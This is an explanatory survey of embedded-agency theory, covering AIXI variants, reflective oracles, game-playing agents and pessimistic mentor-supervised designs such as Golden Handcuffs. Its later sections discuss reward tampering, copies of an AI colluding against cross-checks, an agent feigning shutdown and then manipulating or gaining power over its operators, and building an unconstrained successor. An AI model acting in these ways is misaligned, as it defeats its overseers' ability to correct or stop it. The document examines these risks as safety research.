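*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the criticism with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Nothing in the game can hurt him, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, and her own decision is one of the facts about it. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. Her brain is made of the same matter as everything else, so the world can damage or improve it.

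AIXI describes Alexei precisely, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally precise theory of Emmy, whom they call an embedded agent. They argue that Emmy faces problems that Alexei does not have at all, so a version of Alexei that needed less computation would not solve them. They do not object to AIXI being impossible to run, since a theory can explain something without being practical.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example that Legg–Hutter intelligence cannot handle. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation, which heats the agent's processor, and a thermometer in the box destroys every prize if it detects too much heat. The standard theory cannot represent the thermometer's effect because its environments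 respond only to the agent's actions. Two machines that send the same actions get the same reward, however much calculation each has done.

Soares also shows that limiting the agent's computing power is not enough. An agent that considers only programs that run for at most t steps per cycle, as AIXItl does, needs more than t steps per cycle to run them all. Any world that contains the agent must then also run for more than t steps per cycle, so the agent gives zero probability to every world in which it could exist.

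Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, asks what a robot based on AIXI would expect to see after dropping an anvil on its own head. A robot that has spent its whole life in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. The essay is a dialogue in which a defender of AIXI suggests giving the robot a scanner that reads its own transistors. The robot would then learn to predict the scanner's readings, but it would still assume that its future actions will follow from correct reasoning about its present memories. The defender next suggests lowering the robot's reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. But this teaches the robot what its programmers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. The robot may also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button that delivers them.

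Bensinger's claim that AIXI cannot conclude that it will die is too strong. Martin and colleagues showed two years later that programs that stop producing output can represent death in AIXI's beliefs. AIXI can also consider programs in which dropping the anvil leads to zero reward forever. Like any other learner, AIXI may misjudge the danger if it has never seen an anvil fall.

The argument is more convincing for damage that leaves the agent running. Every later "max" in AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best action available at that time, so AIXI would evaluate a blow that impaired its judgement for a week as if it would still choose well all week. People avoid such blows partly because they have seen what happens to others and know that their own brains are similar. Bensinger points out that AIXI cannot reason this way because it does not count itself among the minds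 it observes.

### Two AIXI agents and a pair of coins

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and Player 2 gets a reward of 1 if they differ. If an AIXI agent with a sensible prior played this game repeatedly against a simple program that cycles through heads, heads, tails, it would soon learn the pattern and win nearly every round. But if two AIXI agents play each other, neither has a hypothesis that describes the other exactly, because no program computes an AIXI agent.

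Giving both players the missing hypothesis would not help by itself. If Player 1 could work out that Player 2 was about to show heads, it would show heads too. Player 2, being equally capable, would foresee this and show tails, which Player 1 would foresee in turn. If each player tried to predict the other by running the other's program, Player 1 would simulate Player 2 simulating Player 1, and so on, and neither would finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to guess which of two cups holds poison by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think.

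The two agents might still play well. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable predictor even if the true world is not among its hypotheses. But the known guarantees about its actions require the true world to be among its hypotheses, so nobody has proved that two AIXI agents would learn to play this game well.

Game theorists had met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game and learn about one another by Bayes' rule. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who believe their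 rivals' strategies come from that set.

It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain the best reply to any belief about which of them a rival follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that the game repeats and every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the rival defects, and then defects for ever. The best reply is then always in the set. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that if the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the rival's last move, the best reply to some beliefs is outside the set.

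Adding the missing best replies one at a time does not work either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) describes the resulting loop. Adding Player 1's best strategy to the set changes Player 2's beliefs, and Player 2's best strategy may then be one outside the set. Adding that strategy changes Player 1's beliefs, and so on. The set has to contain all the best replies from the start.

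### Predicting one's own actions

In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed "space-time embedded intelligence", a way of putting the agent into the world. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. There are no separate channels for actions and observations, and the world can overwrite any part of the agent.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this framework elegant, but critics doubt that it explains much. Soares objects that it requires a probability distribution already describing our beliefs about the environment, which a theory of learning should supply. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the world who chooses which agent to put there. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*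 (2025), Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

Wyeth and Hutter examine a much smaller change. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and predict only its observations and rewards. In the variant they call joint AIXI, every hypothesis is a program that generates the whole history, including the actions. The agent still chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but its own actions now count as evidence about the world.

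Suppose that joint AIXI has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the agent presses the left button with probability 0.9, and pressing it gives a reward of 1. Under the second, the agent presses it with probability 0.1, and pressing it gives no reward. Ordinary AIXI would value the left button at 0.5. Joint AIXI treats pressing the button as evidence for the first hypothesis, which raises that hypothesis's probability to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, so it values the button at 0.9. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

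Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where each action is 0 or 1 and the percept copies it. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct record of percepts shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI cannot fail this way. If it gives the program "copy the action" a starting weight of 1/1,000, for instance, the probability it assigns to the correct record never falls below 1/1,000, so it must eventually become almost certain of each new percept.

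The difference arises because joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions. A program that copies actions perfectly but generates them by coin toss loses half its weight in every cycle. An adversary who knows joint AIXI's beliefs can choose actions that keep the good programs from dominating those beliefs. The sequence of actions must be incomputable, because otherwise some program would predict it along with the percepts.

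A small correction called normalisation reverses this result. It rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to exactly 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version eventually predicts the percepts of any computable, deterministic environment almost perfectly, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Together, the two theorems imply that the original version's error consists of probability it assigns to no percept. If it kept giving substantial probability to a wrong percept, the normalised version would too. The treatment of missing probability therefore decides whether joint AIXI can learn to predict a copying machine, as well as whether an agent with negative rewards seeks its own death.

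Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. In the proofs an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI would pick its own and may never produce the harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes better guarantees difficult to prove. The positive theorem also does not cover environments with randomness or establish how long learning takes, and good predictions do not guarantee good actions, as the do-nothing agent showed.

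The result still supports the approach of *AIXI Agent foundations*, which introduces a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. It argues that researchers should state informal complaints about AIXI rigorously within the theory, and predicts that many of the problems can be repaired or will not arise in practice. In this case, a failure that critics had taken for granted turned out to depend on a technical detail and an adversary.

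### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, deal with the matching-pennies problem more directly. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult it, whereas an oracle that answers questions about ordinary programs normally cannot answer the same questions about programs that consult it.

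Each question has three parts: a program T, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, an input x, and a number p between 0 and 1. The oracle has to determine whether T, given x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues state the rules for its answer O as follows:

$$P(T(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad P(T(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

An answer of 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". If neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. This happens when the probability is exactly p, and can also happen when T might run for ever without output.

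The oracle's freedom to answer at random prevents contradictions. Without it, a program could cause a contradiction by asking the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then doing the opposite of what the answer predicts.

| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
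| 1 | 0 | Always "no" | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always "no" | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Always "yes" | No |

An oracle satisfies its own rules on this question only if it answers by tossing a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once.

An agent can use the oracle to predict another agent without simulating it. It first asks whether the probability that the other agent shows heads is above 1/2, then asks about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten questions determine the probability to within about a thousandth. The oracle also assigns the probability that would otherwise be lost when programs stop producing output, so every hypothesis becomes an ordinary probability distribution.

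The agent also uses the oracle to choose its action. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2, where V(A) and V(B) are the values of its two actions, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers "yes" if A is better and "no" if B is better, and the agent takes the better action. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

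Suppose Player 2 shows heads with probability q in a single round of matching pennies. Heads is worth q to Player 1 and tails is worth 1 − q, so the formula gives q. If q were 0.6, Player 1 would certainly show heads. Player 2 would then certainly show tails, so q would be 0 instead of 0.6. Any value other than one half leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle's answers must therefore make both players show heads with probability one half, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, and nobody has to program the players to randomise.

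Leike and colleagues proved that there is a limit-computable oracle of this kind, which makes the theory more useful because a computer can approximate the oracle. Their program builds it in stages. At stage k, it tries answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs those questions are about for k steps to check that nothing contradicts the rules. If it cannot extend its current answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. It revises each answer only a finite number of times, so the answers eventually settle.

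Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs with access to the oracle. Its best policy is also such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents exactly like it. With an unending future, the original AIXI is limit-computable only if it settles for near-optimal actions, a compromise reflective AIXI avoids because the oracle breaks ties. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

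### Learning to play against equals

An agent that can represent its rival still has to learn how the rival plays. Leike and colleagues show that this learning can fail if the agents do not know which game they are in. In their example, Player 1 always repeats heads, heads, tails, and Player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three, although it could win every round by always showing heads. Player 2 wins one round in three, although it could win every round by showing the opposite of Player 1's predictable move. Both have dogmatic priors, so neither tries anything else, even though each gives some probability to the other's true strategy.

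Agents that use Thompson sampling escape this trap because they keep experimenting. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use it, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing an almost optimal reply to the others approaches 1. But according to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling is one of the methods that eventually lead an agent to destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself. The theorem is therefore less reassuring for games in which a wrong move is fatal than for coin games.

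The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues covers the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which the players know the game and simply maximise expected reward. Leike and Taylor, who co-wrote both papers, concede in the later one that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution. The new proof constructs a single strategy that acts as a mixture of all strategies a program with the oracle can follow. If each player starts by expecting the others to play this mixture, their behaviour eventually becomes close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

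Earlier theorems had suggested that no large set of strategies could have this property. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that learning fails in games like matching pennies if a tiny random amount is added to each reward. The two actions then almost never have the same value, so a rational player has no reason to randomise, and a player who does not randomise is easy to exploit once the other player can predict its moves. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow rewards to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but it makes the result depend on exact ties, which a real system would rarely find because it only estimates the values of its actions.

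The proof also assumes that all players consult the same oracle, although there are many reflective oracles. Suppose two drivers approach each other on an empty road and are safe only if both keep left or both keep right. Either outcome is consistent, and a shared oracle selects one of them for both drivers. If one driver's oracle selected left and the other's selected right, each driver would have consistent beliefs, but they would still crash. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify a common oracle for people in general. They speculate that it may be a reasonable model of people who share a culture, or of the parts of a single mind.

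### Recognising oneself in others

Reflective AIXI can model agents as capable as itself, but it still treats its own policy as separate from the world. Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own behaviour, also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. As in joint AIXI, each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. Unlike joint AIXI's hypotheses, the agent's hypotheses include the actual universe, which contains the agent itself, so its predictions converge to the truth on the history that actually occurs.

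Meulemans and colleagues achieve this in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles to whole universes. The second replaces the oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that programs among its hypotheses can use to make their own predictions. They prove that such a predictor exists.

Because the universal prior favours short programs, these agents expect other agents to resemble them. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents of the same complexity take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of one agent take only 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the description twice. The prior therefore gives a universe with two copies far more weight than any particular universe with two unrelated agents. The agent's own choices are then evidence about what others will do.

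This can change how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so in classical game theory the rational choice is to defect. But an agent that believes there is an 80% chance that the other will make the same choice as itself can expect 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it will cooperate whenever it puts the chance of a matching choice above 5/7, or about 71%. Two exact copies that know they are copies will both cooperate.

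The conclusion depends on evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Its choice does not cause the other player's choice, so it defects even against its own twin. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the evidential theory: it offers agents new ways to cooperate, and it fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and do not easily represent interventions. Cooperation is therefore partly a reason for choosing the theory as well as a result of it. Cooperation is also not always desirable. If people have several copies of an AI system check one another's work, the same reasoning could help the copies collude.

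The paper introduces new kinds of equilibrium to describe the behaviour such agents settle into. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent's policy is the best reply according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. In an "embedded equilibrium", each policy is the best reply given how similar the agents really are. Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. An agent can therefore settle into a policy that depends on false beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

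Self-prediction makes such beliefs harder to form. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, and calculating what it would get by taking the five means dividing zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof may even choose the five because it has proved that "if I take the ten, I get nothing". Choosing the five makes that statement true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.

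Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring the agent to assign every possible history a nonzero probability. But an agent that is almost sure it will not take the five must judge that option by the unlikely universes in which it does. If those universes are strange in other ways, its estimate may be wrong, and the agent will not correct it from experience unless it takes the five.

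### Agents for whom thinking costs nothing

Every agent above that can model its equals has unlimited time to think. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the main limitations of reflective oracles, because such agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, but an agent with unlimited computing power would know both. Real agents are often uncertain about what follows from what they know, and ordinary probability theory does not describe this kind of uncertainty. "Logical induction", which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is an early attempt to describe it.

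For the same reason, none of these agents can properly play Soares's game with the thermometer. Their hypotheses may now include the agents themselves, but they describe an agent only by its actions and percepts. The heat its calculations produce, the electricity they use and the time they take have no effect on its reward. Everitt and colleagues' theorems about self-modification have a similar limit, since they too assume perfect calculation.

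Much of what people fear about superintelligence is that an AI system could design a faster processor or a more efficient algorithm for itself, then use that improvement to find the next one. Reflective AIXI leaves this process out. Its agent can already calculate everything, so such improvements are worthless to it, and the model gives no reason to expect them and no way to predict where they would lead. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the model's main limitation, and they leave open how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

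## A pessimistic agent that hands control to a mentor

A universal agent that must eventually do well everywhere will try fatal actions, while one that trusts its prior may never discover better actions. One way out is to let a mentor do the exploring. A mentor is a policy that people have reason to trust, such as a human operator or a program they have already checked. Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen published such a design, the Golden Handcuffs agent, in April 2026. They prove that the share of time in which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that its pursuit of reward never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it.

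### A punishment that never arrives

The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers let its hypotheses predict one further reward, −L, where L is a large number they choose. If L is 99, every reward the agent actually receives lies in the top hundredth of the range it considers possible, so it could lose far more from a clever new scheme than it could gain. Its position resembles that of an employee in "golden handcuffs", whose pay is so generous that they will not risk leaving.

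The agent never receives the reward of −L, but its experience cannot rule that reward out, because some hypotheses predict ordinary rewards until a particular event first happens and −L for ever afterwards. Until that event happens, such a hypothesis fits the agent's history as well as the true hypothesis does. Hypotheses that predict −L for everyday behaviour soon turn out to be wrong, so the agent becomes wary mainly of what it has not seen before.

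Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior ruins AIXI by attaching almost the same threat to any departure from one arbitrary policy. Ebtekar and Cohen instead attach the threat to all unprecedented events, and they add mentors so that the agent does not stay stuck.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose L is 99 and values are scaled so that a steady reward of 1 has value 1. The agent believes a plan will lead to a reward of −99 forever with probability p, and will otherwise give a reward of 1 in every cycle. The plan's value is then (1 − p) − 99p = 1 − 100p.

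| Probability of −99 for ever | Value of the plan | Who acts if this is the best plan available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | The agent |
| 1% | 0 | The agent |
| 2% | −1 | A mentor |
| 5% | −4 | A mentor |

A mentor takes over when even the best plan is worth −1 or less, which here means a chance of disaster of 2% or more. But the agent becomes cautious at much lower risks. Suppose that honest work gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle and that successful tampering with the reward signal would give 1. If failure meant a reward of 0 forever, an ordinary agent would tamper if it put the chance of failure below 40%. With a penalty of −99, the agent would tamper only if it put that chance below 0.4%.

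### When a mentor takes over

The agent calls a mentor in two cases, when its best plan has a low value and when it explores at random. In cycle t, it begins a stretch of exploration with probability t^(−1/3). It picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) cycles, where γ is the discount. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its universal prior, as AIXI would. Ebtekar and Cohen call this part of the agent the optimising policy.

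The agent needs the random exploration because it can learn what its mentors can achieve only by watching them. With a discount of 0.9, the chance of starting to explore is 1 in 100 by the millionth cycle, and each stretch lasts about 23 cycles, so mentors are exploring about a fifth of the time. By the billionth cycle, the chance is 1 in 1,000 and mentors are exploring about 3% of the time. That share keeps falling towards zero, but exploration never stops for good.

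The safety trigger applies only a limited number of times. Whenever it does, the agent has given a substantial probability to negative rewards that never come, and the hypotheses behind the false alarm lose weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of such cycles, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment μ. If L is 99, the discount is 0.9 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 686,000 cycles. A human mentor would find that a heavy workload, though a finite one.

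### Performance against the best mentor

The first main theorem concerns regret, with the best mentor as the comparison. For any small margin ε,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\#\{t\le T:\ \max_\tau V_\mu^{\tau}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\mathrm{GH}}(h_{<t})\ge\epsilon\}\big]}{T^{2/3+\epsilon}}=0$$

Here V is the expected discounted reward in the true environment from the history h so far, GH is the Golden Handcuffs agent, and τ ranges over the mentors, except those the agent picks too rarely. The expression in square brackets counts the cycles, among the first T, in which the best of these mentors would do better than the agent by at least ε. If the true rewards are never negative, this count grows more slowly than T to the power 2/3 + ε, so the fraction of such cycles tends to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever do better than its mentors, though it could.

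The agent is compared with the mentor afresh in every cycle, starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. If the agent has ruined its surroundings, the comparison is with a mentor who would have to act in those same surroundings. No such theorem could hold for fully general environments without this allowance, because one irreversible mistake can make an agent lose all the reward it might later have received.

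The theorem is also much weaker over realistic periods than the formula suggests. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the sum of the squared shortfalls explicitly, and with a single mentor the bound's main term is 4(L + 2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w_μ). The sum cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. With L at 99 and a true environment of 1,000 bits, that takes about 2 × 10²² cycles, or some 700,000 years at a billion cycles per second. This is a worst-case bound, so the agent might learn far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

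### Events that a short program can recognise

The safety theorem covers events that are simple in a particular sense. Imagine a program that reads the record of the agent's life from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and must halt at exactly one chosen point. The length of the shortest program that does this is the stopping complexity of the history up to that point:

$$K_{\mathrm{stop}}(x)=\min\{\ell(p):\ p\ \text{halts immediately after reading the last symbol of}\ x\}$$

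Stopping complexity can be much lower than Kolmogorov complexity. A record that contains ten years of video takes an enormous program to reproduce. But if the record ends when a warning light first comes on, a program that halts when it detects the light may be short.

In the theorem, an event E is a property of histories that some program can always check, and K(E) is the length of the shortest such program. A program can halt when E first happens by running this check after each symbol, so the stopping complexity at that moment is at most K(E) plus a constant. Halting at the thousandth occurrence takes a few more bits, because the program must also contain the number 1,000.

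The proof combines this idea with the threat of −L. The agent's hypotheses include programs with two parts. One part simulates the world, and the other reads the history and, once it halts, changes every later reward to −L. Until it halts, the agent's experience gives no evidence against the second part. Let m be what Ebtekar and Cohen call the stopping probability, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts at exactly the present moment. The agent must then assign a probability of at least cm to receiving −L forever, where c is a constant that depends on the reference machine. No policy can be worth more than 1 − (L + 1)cm, so for large enough m the value falls to −1 and a mentor takes over. With L = 99 and p = cm, this bound is the earlier formula, 1 − 100p.

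The same calculation applies just after the agent has chosen an action but before it sees the result. If the action would complete a simple event for the first time, its value is −1 or less. The optimising policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses this one. The theorem is

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the optimising policy never causes } E \text{ before a mentor does}$$

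where C is another constant that depends on the machine.

Designers do not have to know what E is, because a single choice of L covers every event below the corresponding length, including disasters that nobody has thought of. If such an event happens in some other way, the agent hands over control at once, and the mentor can then switch it off. Most moments do not set off this alarm, because a program can halt only once in any history. The stopping probabilities over the agent's lifetime therefore add up to at most 1, so at most fifty moments can have a stopping probability of 2% or higher.

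The protection weakens as precedents accumulate. If L is 1,024 times as large as the theorem requires, the formula implies that mentors must cause about the first 37 occurrences of the event. After that, the agent may cause it too. This is sensible when mentors repeat useful actions, but it also happens when they repeat bad ones.

### Two earlier designs

The earlier agent in the sealed room, which Cohen and colleagues first described in 2019, also uses a human mentor. It hands whole episodes to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Cohen and colleagues assumed that dangerous models of the world need more memory. To test the general idea behind this assumption, they looked at programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning. Among those with above-median scores, programs for larger environments used more memory. This is weak support, since the comparison did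 not involve any model that gave an agent a reason to seek power. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up, still relies on an assumption of this kind.

The second design is closer to Golden Handcuffs and needs no sealed room. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. The agent then judges each plan by the worst result under any hypothesis it has kept.

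Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar plan earns a reward of 0.6 under all of them, while a novel plan earns 1 under the first and third and 0 under the second. An ordinary agent values the novel plan at 0.7 and chooses it. With β at 85%, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two hypotheses, values the novel plan at 0 and chooses the familiar one. With β at 50%, it keeps only the first hypothesis and chooses the novel plan.

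Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that it respects precedent, provided its hypotheses include the relevant threats. The probability that it ever causes an event before its mentor does is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the hypothesis that matches the real world until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires setting β at 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first watch its mentor act for a while, which would raise the weight of such hypotheses before the agent took control.

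Golden Handcuffs improves on this design. Its safety theorem holds with certainty rather than with high probability, and its performance theorem bounds how often the agent falls short, while the older one describes only what happens in the limit. The newer agent also doesn't need a separate worst-case rule, because ordinary averaging makes it cautious once −L is among the possible rewards.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism would discourage reward tampering. An ordinary agent may tamper to find out whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or only on the signal they enter. A pessimistic agent that still considers both hypotheses expects a low reward from tampering, because the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter stress that their argument is only plausible, and that the worry about tampering deserves more weight than the reassurance.

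A pessimistic agent does not simply copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, often enough for an outside observer to distinguish it from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage, because an agent that could only imitate would be less useful.

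### Harms that the guarantee does not cover

The theorem about simple events requires a very large L. An L of 99 would not protect against any realistic event, because 99 is less than 2⁷ and so K(E) + C could be at most 6 bits. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L. The main term of the performance bound grows with the square of L, so each doubling multiplies the number of cycles before the bound becomes informative by about 64. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the trade-off between safety and performance and think that only experiments can show whether an acceptable balance exists.

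Many serious harms may have no short description. A program can easily check a record of actions for "the agent presses the red button", but to check for "the agent's advice makes people lonelier" it would have to pick out people and their loneliness from raw sensor data. An event must also be a property of the agent's own history, so a chemical leak that no sensor records is covered only if the actions that cause it form a recognisable pattern.

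Delayed harm raises a similar difficulty. In a blog post with the same title as the 2020 paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen points out that "taking an action that will probably cause a disaster" is an event that happens immediately. The older theorem applies to this event if a program can check for it within the permitted time and memory. Golden Handcuffs has no such time limit, but the program must still be short, and a program that predicts disasters may need a detailed model of the world.

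The agent also avoids good surprises. If no mentor can find a cure for a disease, the first cure may be an unprecedented event that the optimising policy cannot bring about. More capable or more adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using formal verification to establish that these mentors are safe. But this moves much of the problem to the mentors, since somebody would have to build a safe program with the abilities the agent lacks. The same limitation means, as a reader of Cohen's post noted, that the agent cannot take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If an emergency calls for an unprecedented response, a mentor has to provide it.

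The theorem doesn't limit what mentors do, so the agent's guarantee still holds if a mentor causes a catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor also inherits the results of what other policies have done. For example, an agent that has learned to drive a lorry fast along a mountain road may hand the wheel to a person who would never have driven at that speed. That person may crash even if they are normally a safe driver. Random exploration makes such handovers likely because it can start in any cycle, whether or not the mentor can take over safely at that point.

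The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the new one. If building a successor counts as a simple event, a large enough L would prevent it, but an agent could also create one gradually through ordinary programming. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as an unsolved problem.

Ebtekar and Cohen are more optimistic that the agent won't resist handing over control. The optimising policy plans as if no mentor would ever interrupt it, so it has no incentive to prevent interruptions. A similar idea for off switches has a known weakness. An agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing might still learn that its operators will scrap it if it keeps running, and so pretend to be off. Pretending reduces its reward, which gives it a motive to persuade the operators or gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect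 their design to be more robust because the agent's own calculations trigger the handover, but they have not proved this.

The safety proof works whether missing probability counts as death, with a reward of zero, or as the worst possible outcome, as under the Choquet integral. These two choices can give different values because −L is negative, but the proof uses only the fact that no future is worth more than 1.

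The most basic obstacle is that the agent, like AIXI, is incomputable. No algorithm can even determine in every case whether a mentor should take over. Designers could limit the protection to events that a program can check quickly, as Cohen and Hutter did, but the resulting algorithm would still be extremely slow.

### Attempts to build a pessimistic agent

Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments with Golden Handcuffs to later work. But in 2021 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out safety research, built a simplified variant of the 2020 agent, with Cohen as research mentor. As *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes, the team modified Q-learning so that the learner keeps a range of estimates for each action's value and acts on an estimate from the lower half of that range. They tested it on a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping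 over the edge meant a reward of 0 for ever.

The learner eventually stopped asking its mentor for help, earned more than the mentor did and never fell. This shows that pessimism and a mentor's help can work together in a running program, but it does not test the more ambitious part of the theory. The mentor chose randomly among safe actions, so it was easy to beat. The grid had a limited number of squares and one kind of disaster, while the theorems concern kinds of disaster that nobody has listed in advance. The team planned to move on to balancing a pole on a cart.

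In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes a version that developers could train. One network, the adversary, learns a model of the world. It is trained to predict low rewards for the agent while still explaining past data nearly as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model. If every lie in the training data led to very low reward, the adversary can predict very low reward even for lies that no person would detect, so the agent learns to avoid those too.

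An adversary that can find a plausible disaster behind every action would leave the agent unable to act. Cohen's example is the hypothesis that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. He suggests limiting pessimism to particular questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and remaining neutral about the rest. This would make the agent more useful, but it would weaken the protection against dangers designers had not named, which was the original attraction of pessimism. The theory also may not carry over to a trained adversary, because the theorems rely on the prior containing every short hypothesis, and a network might fail to find the one that matters.

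Cohen himself doubted in 2020 that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would be useful, and he thought practical approximations might lose the safety guarantee. He later observed that if the agent were too cautious, it would at least fail without causing a catastrophe.

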